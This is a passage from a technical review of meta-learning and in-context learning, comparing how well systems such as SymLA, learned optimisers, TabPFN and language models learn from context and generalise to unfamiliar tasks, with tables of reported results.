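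It scored 289 on Hopper, even though it had trained on that environment, while MetaGenRL scored 2,439. Poor results in new environments therefore aren't always a problem of transfer.

The learned loss function transferred well to Hopper but not to Lunar. After training on Cheetah and Hopper, it scored only 18 on Lunar, well below PPO. Adding two more walking robots to its training lowered the score to −148. Even a version trained on Lunar and three robots scored only −71 on Lunar. Transfer to Cheetah was better. A version trained on Lunar, Hopper and two other robots scored 3,106 there, about twice PPO's score, but TD3, another hand-designed method, reached 8,315.

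Kirsch attributes the better transfer to the separation between the loss function and the agent. The loss function has about 15,000 weights, compared with 384,000 in the policy and critic, and it can't directly specify the policy's actions. A recurrent network with $n$ activations, by contrast, has about $n^2$ weights in which to store facts about its training environments. This explanation is plausible, but MetaGenRL also benefits from two hand-designed parts, gradient descent and the rule for training the critic. In one experiment, the agents made no meaningful progress when the loss function received no estimates of future reward. MetaGenRL's transfer is therefore weaker evidence that a wholly learned algorithm can generalise.

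### Building symmetry into the network

An ordinary recurrent network can treat each of its inputs and outputs differently. Kirsch uses slot machines to show why this is a danger. If the left arm pays more than the right in every training task, the network can learn to pull the left arm regardless of the reward it receives. A learning rule that treated both arms alike couldn't do this, because it wouldn't favour either arm before the first reward.

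SymLA, Kirsch's symmetric learning agent, has this property by design. It places a small recurrent network at every connection between an input $a$ and an output $b$. All these small networks share the same weights $\theta$, but each has its own state $h_{ab}$. In simplified form, one step is

$$h_{ab} \leftarrow f_\theta(h_{ab},\, x_a,\, m_b,\, r), \qquad y_b = \sum_a g_\theta(h_{ab}),$$

where $x_a$ is the input, $m_b$ records whether the agent just took action $b$, $r$ is the last reward and $y_b$ is the score for taking action $b$ next. (The full version also passes messages back and forth within the layer.)

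Every pair uses the same functions $f_\theta$ and $g_\theta$, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so swapping two inputs only swaps the corresponding states. The weights $\theta$ therefore can't encode a fact such as "the third input is the angle of the pole", and the agent has to learn it from experience each time. Adding an input or an action also adds states, which gives the agent a larger memory without changing $\theta$.

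Kirsch compared SymLA with an ordinary recurrent network on three standard control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a jointed arm and driving a weak car out of a valley. The two performed about equally well when the inputs and actions had the same order as in training. When he shuffled them, SymLA did as well as before and the ordinary network failed. Shuffling leaves the physical system unchanged, so the ordinary network had learned to control it only with the inputs and actions in their training order.

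SymLA was also the network in the grid world that could relearn which object gave a reward. It started slowly there because its design doesn't let it store the meaning of its inputs, so it has to use part of every task to work that meaning out, even if it never changes.

Symmetry helped less when the new environment was truly different. After meta-training only in a grid world, SymLA did better than a random policy at pole balancing, and the ordinary network didn't. But Kirsch had to mix the grid world's inputs at random during training to make them resemble the cart's continuous measurements, and he describes the generalisation as "still quite limited". Invariance to reordering removes one way of overfitting, but the network still has to learn from its training environments how to explore and how to assign credit to earlier actions.

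### Copying the progress of another learner

Kirsch's later agents, which he calls generally learning agents (GLAs), use a transformer with no built-in symmetry and get their breadth from the data. He first runs PPO in an environment and records its experience as it improves. The transformer then learns to predict the actions of a later, better version of the PPO agent from the experience of earlier ones. If the later version is many updates ahead, the transformer has to improve more from the same experience, so it can learn faster than PPO did.

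On a single task, this method can produce a memoriser. When Kirsch used the best policy's actions as targets in a small grid world, the transformer simply learned that policy. In another task, a four-legged robot (Ant) had to run either forwards or backwards. A transformer trained on both directions could usually infer the right one from its rewards, but in some runs it chose the wrong direction and kept going. A transformer trained on only one direction didn't learn the other from context, so the method had produced task identification at best.

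To widen the range of tasks, Kirsch multiplied the robot's observations and actions by random matrices, much as in the scrambled-digit experiments, so the transformer could no longer memorise which output moves which leg. After training only on scrambled versions of Ant, it improved with experience on a new scrambling, as well as on a reaching arm, the two-legged runner and a pole on a cart.

The agents generally needed fewer steps than PPO to learn, but they stopped improving much earlier and at considerably lower rewards. The result is therefore partial on both learning and generalisation. The agents could still improve when given new bodies, but they didn't reach good final performance. Kirsch expects more varied training, larger models and longer contexts to raise this limit, though his experiments don't test this.

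### Robot arms and unfamiliar games

More recent methods still lose most of their success in new environments. In *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues (2026) trained agents on recorded experience from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. The agent's context encoder turns recent experience into a short vector describing the task, which the policy uses to choose actions. Their method trains the encoder to help predict several steps ahead. The table compares the method's success rate with the range for five other methods.

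| Training environments | Their method, training | Their method, new | Other methods, training | Other methods, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 83.5% | 15.0% | 25.4% to 44.4% | 2.5% to 5.5% |
| 45 | 58.7% | 24.0% | 30.7% to 42.4% | 3.3% to 18.3% |

With 10 training environments, the new method nearly doubled the best earlier result on familiar tasks but still failed 85% of attempts at new ones. With 45 training environments, the gap between familiar and new tasks shrank from 68.5 points to 34.7. About three quarters of that reduction came from worse results on familiar tasks, so transfer improved by less than the gap shrank. The comparison is only rough because the standard versions of the two tests hold out different environments.

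These success rates show a large generalisation gap, but they don't measure how much the agents learned from context during the test. Some of the failures also occurred simply because the recorded experience for a few tasks, such as assembly, contained no successful attempts, and no method could be expected to learn those tasks well.

The same method transferred much better when the new tasks lay between familiar ones. In tests that Nakhaei and colleagues call zero-shot, a robot finger that had to turn an object at various speeds scored 943 on new speeds from the training range and 948 on speeds outside it, some of which fell between those used in training. An Ant robot that had to run in various directions scored 756 within the training range and 411 on new directions beyond it.

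Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues (2023) report a more encouraging result in *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning*. They trained transformers on recordings of expert play in 12 tasks and tested them on four others, both in MiniHack, a set of dungeon puzzles, and in Procgen, a set of video games. The context contained up to seven expert demonstrations of the new task. In both collections, performance rose with the number of demonstrations, with no change to the weights.

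The form of the training data strongly affected transfer. Raparthy and colleagues trained two transformers on 100,000 levels of one dungeon task, then gave each a single demonstration of a different task, a labyrinth. The transformer trained on sequences with several attempts at the same level scored an average of 0.780, while the one trained on one attempt at a time scored −0.323. The second transformer never had an earlier attempt in its context during training, so it had no chance to learn to use one.

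A transformer given expert demonstrations could improve just by copying them. To check, Raparthy and colleagues built a lookup table that repeats the expert's action whenever the agent reaches a state from a demonstration. The games sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of the chosen one, which takes the agent into states that no demonstration contains. The transformer beat the lookup table on the dungeon tasks, though the table did about as well on one of the four video games. So the transformer does more than copy, but its demonstrations showed an expert solving the same level it then had to play. That is an easier problem than discovering the solution from rewards.

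### Learned optimisers

A learned optimiser is a network that trains other networks. In place of a fixed rule such as Adam, it computes each change to the weights $w$ of the network in training:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - f_\phi(g_t, s_t),$$

where $g_t$ is the current gradient, $s_t$ summarises earlier ones and $\phi$ contains the optimiser's own weights, which stay fixed after meta-training. One task is one complete training run. The learning axis measures how far the loss falls during the run, and the generalisation axis measures whether it also falls on other datasets, with other architectures and in larger networks.

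A training run can also be unfamiliar because it is longer than those used in meta-training. Meta-training has to simulate whole training runs, which takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually keep them short. An optimiser that makes fast progress for 1,000 steps may then stall or become unstable over 100,000. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) argues that this bias towards short runs is why learned optimisers often can't compete with hand-designed ones. Its method shifts computation to the later parts of a run where an optimiser starts to fail, and also trains the optimiser to follow expert optimisers. This improved results on long runs and unfamiliar tasks, including language models and image classifiers, using less than seven hours on one high-end processor.

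A learned optimiser can transfer poorly even after meta-training on varied tasks. VeLO was meta-trained on a large and diverse set of tasks, with runs of up to 200,000 steps. *Celo2* (2026) reports that on Atari video games, which differed from those tasks, VeLO stalled at a much lower reward than a well-tuned version of Adam. The paper's own newer optimiser, Celo2, matched Adam on the same games. It was meta-trained only on small image classifiers, with runs of 100 to 2,000 steps, yet it also worked on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, for 50,000 steps and on a task 30,000 times larger than any in its training. The comparison suggests that the form of the update rule can matter more than the breadth of the training tasks, but the two optimisers differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

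By October 2026 the range of transfer had grown further. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) describes an optimiser that was trained on runs of 160 steps and remained effective on unfamiliar language tasks for 100,000 steps, 625 times as long. It also beat Adam at training an image transformer whose kind and size were new to it, and it worked on networks that process graphs. In the main tests it updated all weights except those in the first and last layers, but it also converged when it updated every layer.

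Poor transfer is therefore no longer typical of the best learned optimisers, at least on the benchmarks their developers choose. They have an advantage over RL² because, like MAML and MetaGenRL, they receive a gradient, which points towards a lower loss on any task. RL²'s recurrent agent has to infer from rewards alone which changes would help.

### Weak transfer or weak learning?

Kirsch and colleagues compared five learners on the same datasets, which lets us distinguish poor transfer from poor learning. They meta-trained four on scrambled digits. The fifth, plain gradient descent, updates a classifier after each example without meta-training. VSML is the supervised-learning relative of SymLA and has the same built-in symmetry. The LSTM is an ordinary recurrent network. The table shows accuracy on the 100th image after 99 labelled examples.

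| Learner | Digits | Clothing | Japanese characters | Random images | Colour photographs | House numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent | 70.3% | 50.8% | 37.9% | 100.0% | 14.8% | 10.2% |
| MAML | 53.7% | 48.4% | 36.3% | 99.8% | 17.4% | 11.3% |
| VSML | 79.0% | 68.5% | 54.7% | 100.0% | 24.1% | 17.5% |
| LSTM | 25.4% | 28.1% | 18.1% | 58.7% | 12.1% | 11.1% |
| Transformer | 73.7% | 62.2% | 53.4% | 100.0% | 19.4% | 14.6% |

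The LSTM scored only 25% on digits, the dataset it trained on, so its 28% on clothing mainly reflects poor learning rather than poor transfer. The most likely cause is its small state. Calling it a narrow learner would wrongly suggest more varied training tasks as the remedy, but those wouldn't give it more room to store examples.

The transformer scored 11 points lower on clothing than on digits, mostly because the clothing data is harder. Gradient descent, which had no meta-training on digits, dropped nearly 20 points. Kirsch and colleagues also meta-trained a transformer on clothing, and it did no better on clothing than the one meta-trained on digits. It could also learn digits, but not as well as the transformer meta-trained on them.

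VSML had the highest accuracy on every dataset except random images, where it tied for the highest. The transformer, which lacks VSML's built-in symmetry, came close, with gaps ranging from about 1 point on Japanese characters to 6 on clothing. So the symmetry improved transfer here without obviously hurting learning, perhaps because the scrambling had already removed any fixed meaning that an ordinary network could have exploited.

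MAML's numbers are surprising, because its meta-learned starting weights made it worse than plain gradient descent on digits by almost 17 points. It was also slightly worse on clothing and Japanese characters, and slightly better only on the two hardest datasets. A general update rule doesn't guarantee that meta-training will help. (The averages come from three meta-training runs, so differences of a point or two mean little.)

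### Tables of data

Tabular models are probably the most successful example of systems that both learn and transfer well. Each task is a table, such as a list of patients with their measurements and diagnoses. The context contains rows with known answers, and the network predicts the answers for other rows in a single pass, without changing its weights.

TabPFN, the best-known family of these models, learns this from artificial tables. According to *TabClustPFN* (2026), a program repeatedly draws a random structural causal model, a set of equations that computes each column from its causes and some noise. The program generates a table from the equations and splits the rows into context and queries, and the network learns to predict the answers to the queries. Meta-training used about 130 million such tables. *Tabular foundation models for in-context prediction of molecular properties* (2026)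 adds that the program keeps drawing new tasks instead of reusing old ones. The network therefore has no short list of familiar tables to store.

Models trained only on artificial tables can transfer well to real tables, all of which are outside their training set. *TabPFN-3* (Prior Labs Team, 2026) reports that one such model beat all others on TabArena, a standard benchmark, including models that people had tuned and combined for each dataset. It can take up to a million rows as context. Its successor, described in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), raised the Elo rating on the benchmark's 51 datasets from 1631 to 1866, a difference that on the usual Elo scale means winning about 79% of head-to-head comparisons.

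A leaderboard compares final accuracy, so it doesn't directly measure the gain from context. But the columns and labels mean something different in every table, and a model with an empty context could hardly do better than guessing, so most of the accuracy must come from the examples. The training tables cover only problems that look like the output of random causal equations, but real tables evidently resemble these closely enough for the model to work on them.

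Tabular foundation models can still perform worse when the rows in the context differ systematically from the queries. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine models on three datasets. For example, the models had to predict who would vote in US elections in the South using examples from other regions. The probability that a model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one generally fell, by between 0.003 and 0.060 depending on the type of difference.

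The models had learned the relation that held in their context, but part of it didn't hold for the queries, and no learner could know that from the examples alone. This is a different problem from failing to learn a new task. Among hand-designed methods for tables, too, the models that do best on matching rows tend to do best on shifted ones. Loza and colleagues found that meta-training on real tables gave no advantage in robustness, but their comparison is unreliable because they count TabPFN-3 as trained on real data, while its developers state that it used none.

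## Where do large language models fall on the two axes?

Large language models learn from context, and larger ones generally learn more. How far this ability extends to new tasks is harder to measure, because nobody can list all the tasks in the models' training text. That text includes translation exercises, quizzes, reviews with star ratings and many other patterns, so someone who writes a new test can't be sure that it contains nothing similar. Kirsch and colleagues didn't have this problem, because they had a complete list of the scramblings in their training data and could make new ones.

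Researchers therefore have to construct tasks that the training text is very unlikely to contain. In *From Copying to Composition* (2026), each prompt gives examples from a made-up language whose word endings express features such as size (small or big) and number (one or many). A program draws new stems and endings for every prompt, with 7,128 possible stems in one version, so a stored vocabulary doesn't help. The program also leaves one combination of features out of the examples for the model to work out, so the model can't just copy the answer.

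The words are new, but the training text surely contains many grammar exercises about real languages that build words in this way. A good score would show that the model had worked out these particular endings from context, but not that it could learn a kind of task with no such precedent. Most tests of language models share this limitation, since it is much easier to invent new answers than a new form of task.

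Training small models from scratch gives researchers more control over what the models have seen. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses RegBench, a dataset of artificial languages. All the strings in one input come from the same finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a few states as it produces symbols. The test uses automata that were absent from training, so the languages are certain to be new to the models. Every model applies twelve layers, but a "looped" model repeats the same two layers, while a "grown" model gains layers during training. Both predicted new languages better than an ordinary transformer. Their lead grew over the first few strings and peaked around the fourth, so architecture can affect how fast a model learns an unseen language. However, these small models are very different from a model trained on much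 of the internet.

### Random labels and meaningless labels

With a model that has already trained on ordinary text, researchers can change the labels in the examples. Pan and colleagues did this in 2023 to separate task recognition from task learning, which alone depends on how inputs and labels are paired. They gave each model three versions of the same classification problem:

| Version | Prompt | Labels in the examples |
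| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold | Ordinary wording | Correct |
| Random | Ordinary wording | Real label words, assigned at random |
| Abstract | No hint about the task | Numbers, letters or symbols that stand consistently for the classes |

In the random version, the pairs contain no useful information, so any accuracy above guessing must come from recognition. In the abstract version, the labels have no useful meaning, so the model must learn from the pairs which symbol goes with which class. Even "0" has some association with "negative" in ordinary text, so Pan and colleagues drew a new assignment of symbols for every prompt.

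The experiments covered three families of models (GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT), with between 350 million and 175 billion weights, on 16 datasets. With random labels, the smallest GPT-3 model was already about 10 points above guessing after eight examples, and neither more examples nor a larger model raised accuracy much. With abstract labels, small models stayed at about the same accuracy as they received more examples, while large models improved steadily. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate with abstract labels as with the correct ones. The largest LLaMA model also improved, but it remained less accurate with abstract labels than with correct ones.

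These results also explain why Min and colleagues found in 2022 that wrong labels hardly hurt performance, which had suggested that language models didn't learn from the pairs at all. Most of their experiments used 16 examples and models with at most 13 billion weights, and at that scale performance comes mostly from recognition.

The abstract version is a fairly clean test of the learning axis, because only the examples show what the symbols mean. It is a weaker test of generalisation, because the difference between positive and negative reviews is already familiar, even if a symbol may be standing for "positive" for the first time. If a model had already identified this as the relevant difference, one labelled review would be enough to settle which symbol was which. The large models needed more examples, perhaps because they also had to work out which difference mattered. Improvement was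 slower on natural language inference, where the model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) give a theoretical reason to expect identification. They assume that the training text is a mixture of hidden tasks, and prove that a model can learn these tasks efficiently from examples in its context, even though the prompt looks quite unlike the training text. In this setting, the examples mostly identify a task that the model can already do. The proof covers only tasks in the mixture, so it doesn't show what a model does with a task outside it, or how many such tasks there are.

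### Recognising a task or copying a neighbour

A model can also improve with examples in a much cruder way, by copying the label of the example most similar to the query. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2024) classifies prompts on two different axes, whether the model recognises the task and whether the context contains an example similar to the query.

Zhao and colleagues measure recognition by taking the model's internal state where a label appears and ranking words by how closely the state resembles them. If the examples pair countries with their capitals, a model that has recognised the task should rank "capital" near the top in some layer. The score is 1 divided by the word's best rank in any layer. For one such prompt the score reached 1, and it dropped to 0 when they replaced the capitals with meaningless words such as "foo".

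Models with up to 40 billion weights behaved differently in the four cases:

| | No similar example | Similar example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Task recognised** | Relies on stored knowledge, so more examples add little | Uses stored knowledge and the example's label |
| **Task not recognised** | Tends to repeat the label of the first example | Copies the label of the similar example |

These axes differ from those of Kirsch and colleagues, but they help explain scores on theirs. When the model recognises the task, one example gives most of the benefit and the curve then flattens. When it doesn't, extra examples help mainly by making it more likely that one resembles the query. Copying from the nearest example is also a learning algorithm, and it works to some extent on almost any task. A model that does this would therefore be fairly general but would learn slowly, since it needs a close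 match for every query.

Zhao and colleagues also put the query itself among the examples, with a wrong label. On tasks familiar from training, smaller models tended to copy the wrong label, while larger ones more often gave the answer they had stored. A large model can therefore appear to learn less from its context because its stored knowledge contradicts the wrong label.

### How the two abilities develop in training

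Pan and colleagues compared finished models. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) applied the random and abstract versions to 17 saved stages of each model's training. They count the two abilities as competing in any interval where one improves and the other declines, each by more than a point. The intensity of the competition is the decline divided by the improvement. For example, if task learning rises by 4 points while recognition falls by 2, the intensity is 0.5.

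All the models showed some competition, and in a few it appeared in more than half of the intervals. Models with stronger average competition tended to have lower final accuracy with correct labels (a correlation of −0.59). In one family of models that differed only in size, competition appeared earlier in the larger models but was generally weaker. Wang, Tang and colleagues suggest that a larger network has room for both abilities.

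"Competition" may be too strong a word for this pattern. Two unrelated quantities that fluctuate will also move in opposite directions about half the time, and the correlation comes from at most eleven models. More usefully, the two abilities often peak at different stages of training. Wang, Tang and colleagues combined predictions from the stage that was best at recognition with predictions from the stage that was best at task learning. Two small models combined this way beat a single model with more than twice their total number of weights.

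### Separate attention heads

If the abilities can peak at different times, they may depend on different parts of the network. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for these parts in models with 3 to 34 billion weights, mainly Llama3-8B. They gave each attention head two scores.

A language model has a vector for every word it can output, and it favours a word when its final state lines up with that word's vector. Let $\mathbf{a}$ be a head's output, $\mathbf{u}_y$ the vector for label $y$, and $P$ the projection onto the space spanned by the label vectors. The two scores are

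$$\text{recognition} = \|P\mathbf{a}\|, \qquad \text{learning} = \frac{\text{average over wrong labels } y' \text{ of } \mathbf{a}\cdot(\mathbf{u}_{y^*} - \mathbf{u}_{y'})}{\|P\mathbf{a}\|},$$

where $y^*$ is the correct label. A head that pushes equally towards "positive" and "negative" can have a high recognition score, but its learning score is zero. A head gets a high learning score if most of its push within the label space is towards the right answer.

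Yang and colleagues then disabled the top 3% of each kind of head and tested the effect on eight-example prompts from seven datasets. They measured accuracy and the share of answers that were valid labels, whether right or wrong.

- Without the recognition heads, the share of valid answers fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed with it.
- Without the learning heads, the share of valid answers fell by only about 10%, but accuracy fell by about 30%. The model still answered with labels and often chose the wrong one.

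Yang and colleagues got a matching result when they damaged the examples. Scrambling the letters of the example texts left nothing to learn from the pairs, and disabling the learning heads then made almost no difference. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1", disabling the original recognition heads had little effect, while disabling the learning heads did as much harm as before.

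This is good evidence that the two functions are separable, but they aren't quite the functions that Pan and colleagues described. Recognition here only means identifying which words are possible answers, so a model that chose randomly between "positive" and "negative" would still recognise the task perfectly. With ordinary labels, a learning head could pick the right one from stored knowledge of what praise sounds like, and these heads attend mostly to the query, as one would expect if they did this. The result with arbitrary labels is therefore better evidence that learning heads help the model use a new pairing.

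Induction heads, which carried out the general strategy in the small Markov-chain transformers, overlapped mainly with the recognition heads. The strongest 10% of induction heads ranked, on average, at about the 80th percentile for recognition but only around the middle for learning. Their role probably differs from the one in the small transformers because the tasks differ. In a Markov chain, copying what followed the same state earlier gives the right probabilities. In a list of labelled reviews, the same operation copies both of the labels that followed "Sentiment:", which gives the model the possible answers but doesn't identify the right one.

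Yang and colleagues also saved the output of the recognition heads from prompts with examples and added it to prompts without any. This alone raised accuracy to about the level that examples normally give. So on ordinary classification tasks, much of the improvement from adding examples comes from identifying which words to answer with. Counting all of it as learning the task would place the model too high on the learning axis. The learning heads' output helped more when the task was writing film reviews with a given sentiment, which has no fixed set of answers.

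### Is in-context learning really learning?

*Illusion or Algorithm?* describes two camps, one that attributes in-context learning to memorising vast amounts of data and one that considers it a real algorithm. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, De Wynter (2025) takes a position between them, concluding that in-context learning is a form of learning but not a robust one.

The conclusion depends on a demanding definition. For de Wynter, a learner $f$ has learned a task if its error stays below some limit $\epsilon$ with high probability,

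$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{error}(f, E) \le \epsilon\big] \ge 1 - \delta,$$

on test data $E$ from any distribution of inputs, including distributions unlike that of the examples. The usual textbook version, called probably approximately correct learning, draws the examples and the test data from the same distribution. The definition of Kirsch and colleagues is looser still, since it requires only that predictions improve as the examples accumulate.

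De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5 on nine tasks with artificial data. The tasks included deciding whether a string contains an even number of zeros, whether it contains the pattern "abcabb", and whether a list of moves leads out of a maze. Prompts contained up to 100 examples. Each task had five sets of test inputs, increasingly different from the examples.

Accuracy rose with the number of examples for every standard type of prompt, and average accuracy was usually highest with 50 to 100 examples. Replacing the instructions with random words lowered accuracy when there were few examples but made little difference when there were many, so the models must have been getting the task from the examples, which counts as learning by the looser definition.

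On one maze task, though, much of the improvement came from learning the answer format. With prompts that contained examples but no instructions, average accuracy rose from 9% with two examples to 77% with 100. The low starting score largely reflects answers in the wrong format, which de Wynter counted as errors. Guessing would give 50%, because the answer was yes or no, so only the last 27 points of the 68-point gain are above guessing.

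Accuracy fell as the test inputs became less like the examples. The average slope was −0.4 for prompts with examples alone and −1.4 for chain-of-thought prompts, which have the model write out intermediate steps. If these are percentage points per test set, as the spread of the scores suggests, accuracy even with chain-of-thought prompts fell by only about 6 points between the most familiar inputs and the least familiar.

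The differences between tasks are more striking. The best average was 94% for finding the pattern and 63% for checking a path through a maze, although a simple finite automaton can do both. Standard methods such as decision trees beat the language models' average on about half the tasks where de Wynter tried them. But those methods were trained on 2,000 examples, twenty times as many as the longest prompt contained.

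Changing the inputs within a task is also a narrower test than the generalisation axis requires, since that axis concerns new tasks. De Wynter's tasks used arbitrary strings and symbols to limit what the models could recall, and the models learned several of them well. Dherin and colleagues' claim that language models can learn new patterns at inference time concerns the learning axis, and de Wynter's results largely support it. Much of the dispute is about whether a process that works less well on shifted inputs counts as learning.

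The experiments also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. De Wynter expected them to do better but still be uneven across tasks. The four models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what language models could do by late 2026.

### Training a model to learn across attempts

Ordinary training on text rewards in-context learning only when it happens to help with the next word. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, train for it directly. Their method, ORBIT, is close in spirit to RL², but it starts from a language model. The training games are rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, and one round works as follows:

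1. Pick a game and fix its hidden details, such as the secret word or the positions of the mines.
2. Let the model play the same game three times, with the record of earlier attempts in its context.
3. Score the whole run by the number of attempts that succeeded, from 0 to 3.
4. Do this four times and compare each score with the average of the four. Adjust the weights to make the choices in above-average runs more likely and those in below-average runs less likely.

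If the four runs score 0, 1, 1 and 2, the average is 1, so training reinforces the last run and discourages the first. A failed first attempt lowers the score only slightly if it reveals something that makes the other two attempts succeed, so training can encourage exploration.

Lin and colleagues tested ORBIT on two games that weren't in its training set. In Maze, the model has to find its way while seeing only the squares next to it. In Mastermind, it has to work out a hidden sequence from feedback on its guesses. They compared ORBIT with the original model, Qwen3-8B, and with a version trained on the same five games one attempt at a time. The table shows how often each succeeded on the third attempt.

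| Unseen game | Original model | Single-attempt training | ORBIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

ORBIT's success rate also rose with each attempt in both games. This improvement within a game is the evidence of learning, because the weights were fixed and only the record of earlier attempts had grown. The model trained on single attempts soon stopped improving or got worse.

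The gain in Maze is less specific to ORBIT than the gain in Mastermind, because single-attempt training produced about two thirds of it and most of the extra exploration. After a failed first attempt, the original model visited 1.6 new squares on its second, compared with 4.1 after single-attempt training and 4.7 with ORBIT. Mastermind resembles Wordle, one of the training games, since both involve finding a hidden sequence from feedback. This similarity alone can't explain ORBIT's result in Mastermind, because the single-attempt model had also trained on Wordle and did worse than the original model.

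ORBIT does not compare performance on new games with performance on familiar ones. Lin and colleagues deliberately left out scores on the five training games, where success tends to level off quickly and memorisation would be hard to rule out. That choice is sensible for showing that learning transfers, but without those scores readers cannot tell how much of the ability is lost in new games.

A larger version with 14 billion weights matched GPT-5.2, a generally much more capable model, on the two unseen games. However, when comparing model sizes, Lin and colleagues reported the stage of training that did best on the third attempt at these same games, which makes the larger version look somewhat better than if they had chosen the stage in advance.

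### Writing down the rule first

Language models can also put what they have learned into words. *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) uses this ability in a method called CoDI. One model receives a few solved examples and writes a general rule, a procedure of three to six steps, and the range of cases to which both apply. It doesn't see the query, so it can't tailor the rule to it. A second model, whose weights never change, then answers the query by following the rule.

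Training changes only the model that writes the rules. Nobody supplies correct rules for this stage. A rule earns a reward if it makes the second model more accurate than usual on that task, and the reward is larger if the second model is also confident in its answer:

$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}}\,(1 + \beta\, R_{\text{confidence}}).$$

One test problem gives a list of moves north, south, east and west, and the model has to decide whether they lead back to the start. In all three examples the answer was yes. The new list ended elsewhere, but the original model, Qwen3-4B, matched it to the example with the same number of moves and answered yes. After CoDI training, the model wrote a rule for tracking coordinates, and following it gave a final position of (2, 2) and the correct answer, no.

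The table gives Qwen3-4B's accuracy on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, separately for tasks of the kind used in training and for new tasks.

| Version | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, answers directly | 29.3% | 53.3% |
| Original, writes a rule first | 30.0% | 38.3% |
| CoDI training, answers directly | 41.3% | 55.6% |
| CoDI training, writes a rule first | 64.7% | 63.0% |
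| The same, without the confidence reward | 62.7% | 53.7% |

The changes in accuracy are more informative than the final gap between familiar and new tasks, because the new tasks were much easier for the original model. CoDI improved accuracy by 35 points on familiar tasks and by about 10 on new ones, so most of the benefit didn't transfer. When the model wrote rules without being trained to, its accuracy on new tasks fell. Leaving out the confidence reward lowered accuracy on familiar tasks by only 2 points but removed almost the whole gain on new ones. This is a rare case in which a single change in training affected generalisation but hardly affected learning.

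CoDI's lead over the original model on new tasks was 12 points with one example and shrank as the number of examples grew. Training therefore helped the model use very short contexts more than it helped with long ones. Part of this improvement must come from general knowledge, now stored in the weights, about what rules tend to look like.

Wang, Wang and colleagues also removed one of three examples at a time and measured how much the meaning of the written rule changed. The average change fell from 0.325 before training to 0.087 afterwards. They take this as evidence that the model now abstracts from all the examples together. That may be right, but a model that recognised the task and reproduced a stored rule would also write nearly the same rule whichever example was missing, and one that relied entirely on memorised rules would score zero. The tasks are "new" only to CoDI's training.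 BIG-Bench has been public for years, so the base model's training text could have included some of them.

### Benchmarks of learning from context

Some recent benchmarks avoid this problem by having people write the material from scratch. In *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), specialists wrote 500 contexts containing knowledge that models are unlikely to have, such as the laws of a fictional country, the syntax of an invented programming language or the manual for a made-up fleet of delivery drones. Some contexts alter real facts or draw on obscure or recent ones. A model has to use this material to solve 1,899 tasks.

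Dou and colleagues found that a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks without the context. Most benchmarks leave out this starting score. With the context, ten leading models from 2025 solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Nearly all of that success must have depended on the context.

The scores look low partly because of how the benchmark counts success. According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page, an answer counts only if it meets every requirement on a list, and the average list has 16.6 of them. A model that met each requirement 90% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about 17% of tasks with lists of that length, so a model with that score could still have learned a good deal of the material. Format errors also contributed to about a third or more of failures.

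Most tasks state the rules, and the model has to apply them. In the category closest to learning from examples, the model has to discover a law from experimental data or work out how a simulated environment behaves. The average score there was 11.8%, about 6 points lower than elsewhere. The specialists' material is new, but as Dou and colleagues point out, the reasoning needed to use it comes from the model's earlier training. A high score would show that a model can take in unfamiliar facts and rules, but would be weaker evidence that it could learn a task that required an unfamiliar way of reasoning.

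Two related benchmarks cover other kinds of material. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* page describes 405 tasks based on messy everyday records, such as conversations and scattered notes. *CLBench-V* adds images, and the best of the six models tested scored 0.28 overall. One model was best at acquiring the new knowledge and another at applying it, so a single score for learning from context doesn't always show which step failed.

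### What a score on ARC-AGI-3 can show

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to act to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the leading language models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

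This is a large improvement in playing unfamiliar games, but we can't tell from the final scores how much of it comes from learning during the game. One agent could reach 70% by zero-shot generalisation, having practised on so many similar games that it recognises what to do almost from the first screen. Another could reach the same score by pressing buttons at random, noticing what happens and gradually working out the rules.

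The rise since March is ambiguous for the same reason. Newer models may be better at learning within a game, or they may have been trained more on games of this kind, which would make the test games less new to them. Either change, or both, would raise the score. The difference of almost 30 points between the two set-ups shows that the result also depends on the software around the model, which can affect what information the model receives and retains.

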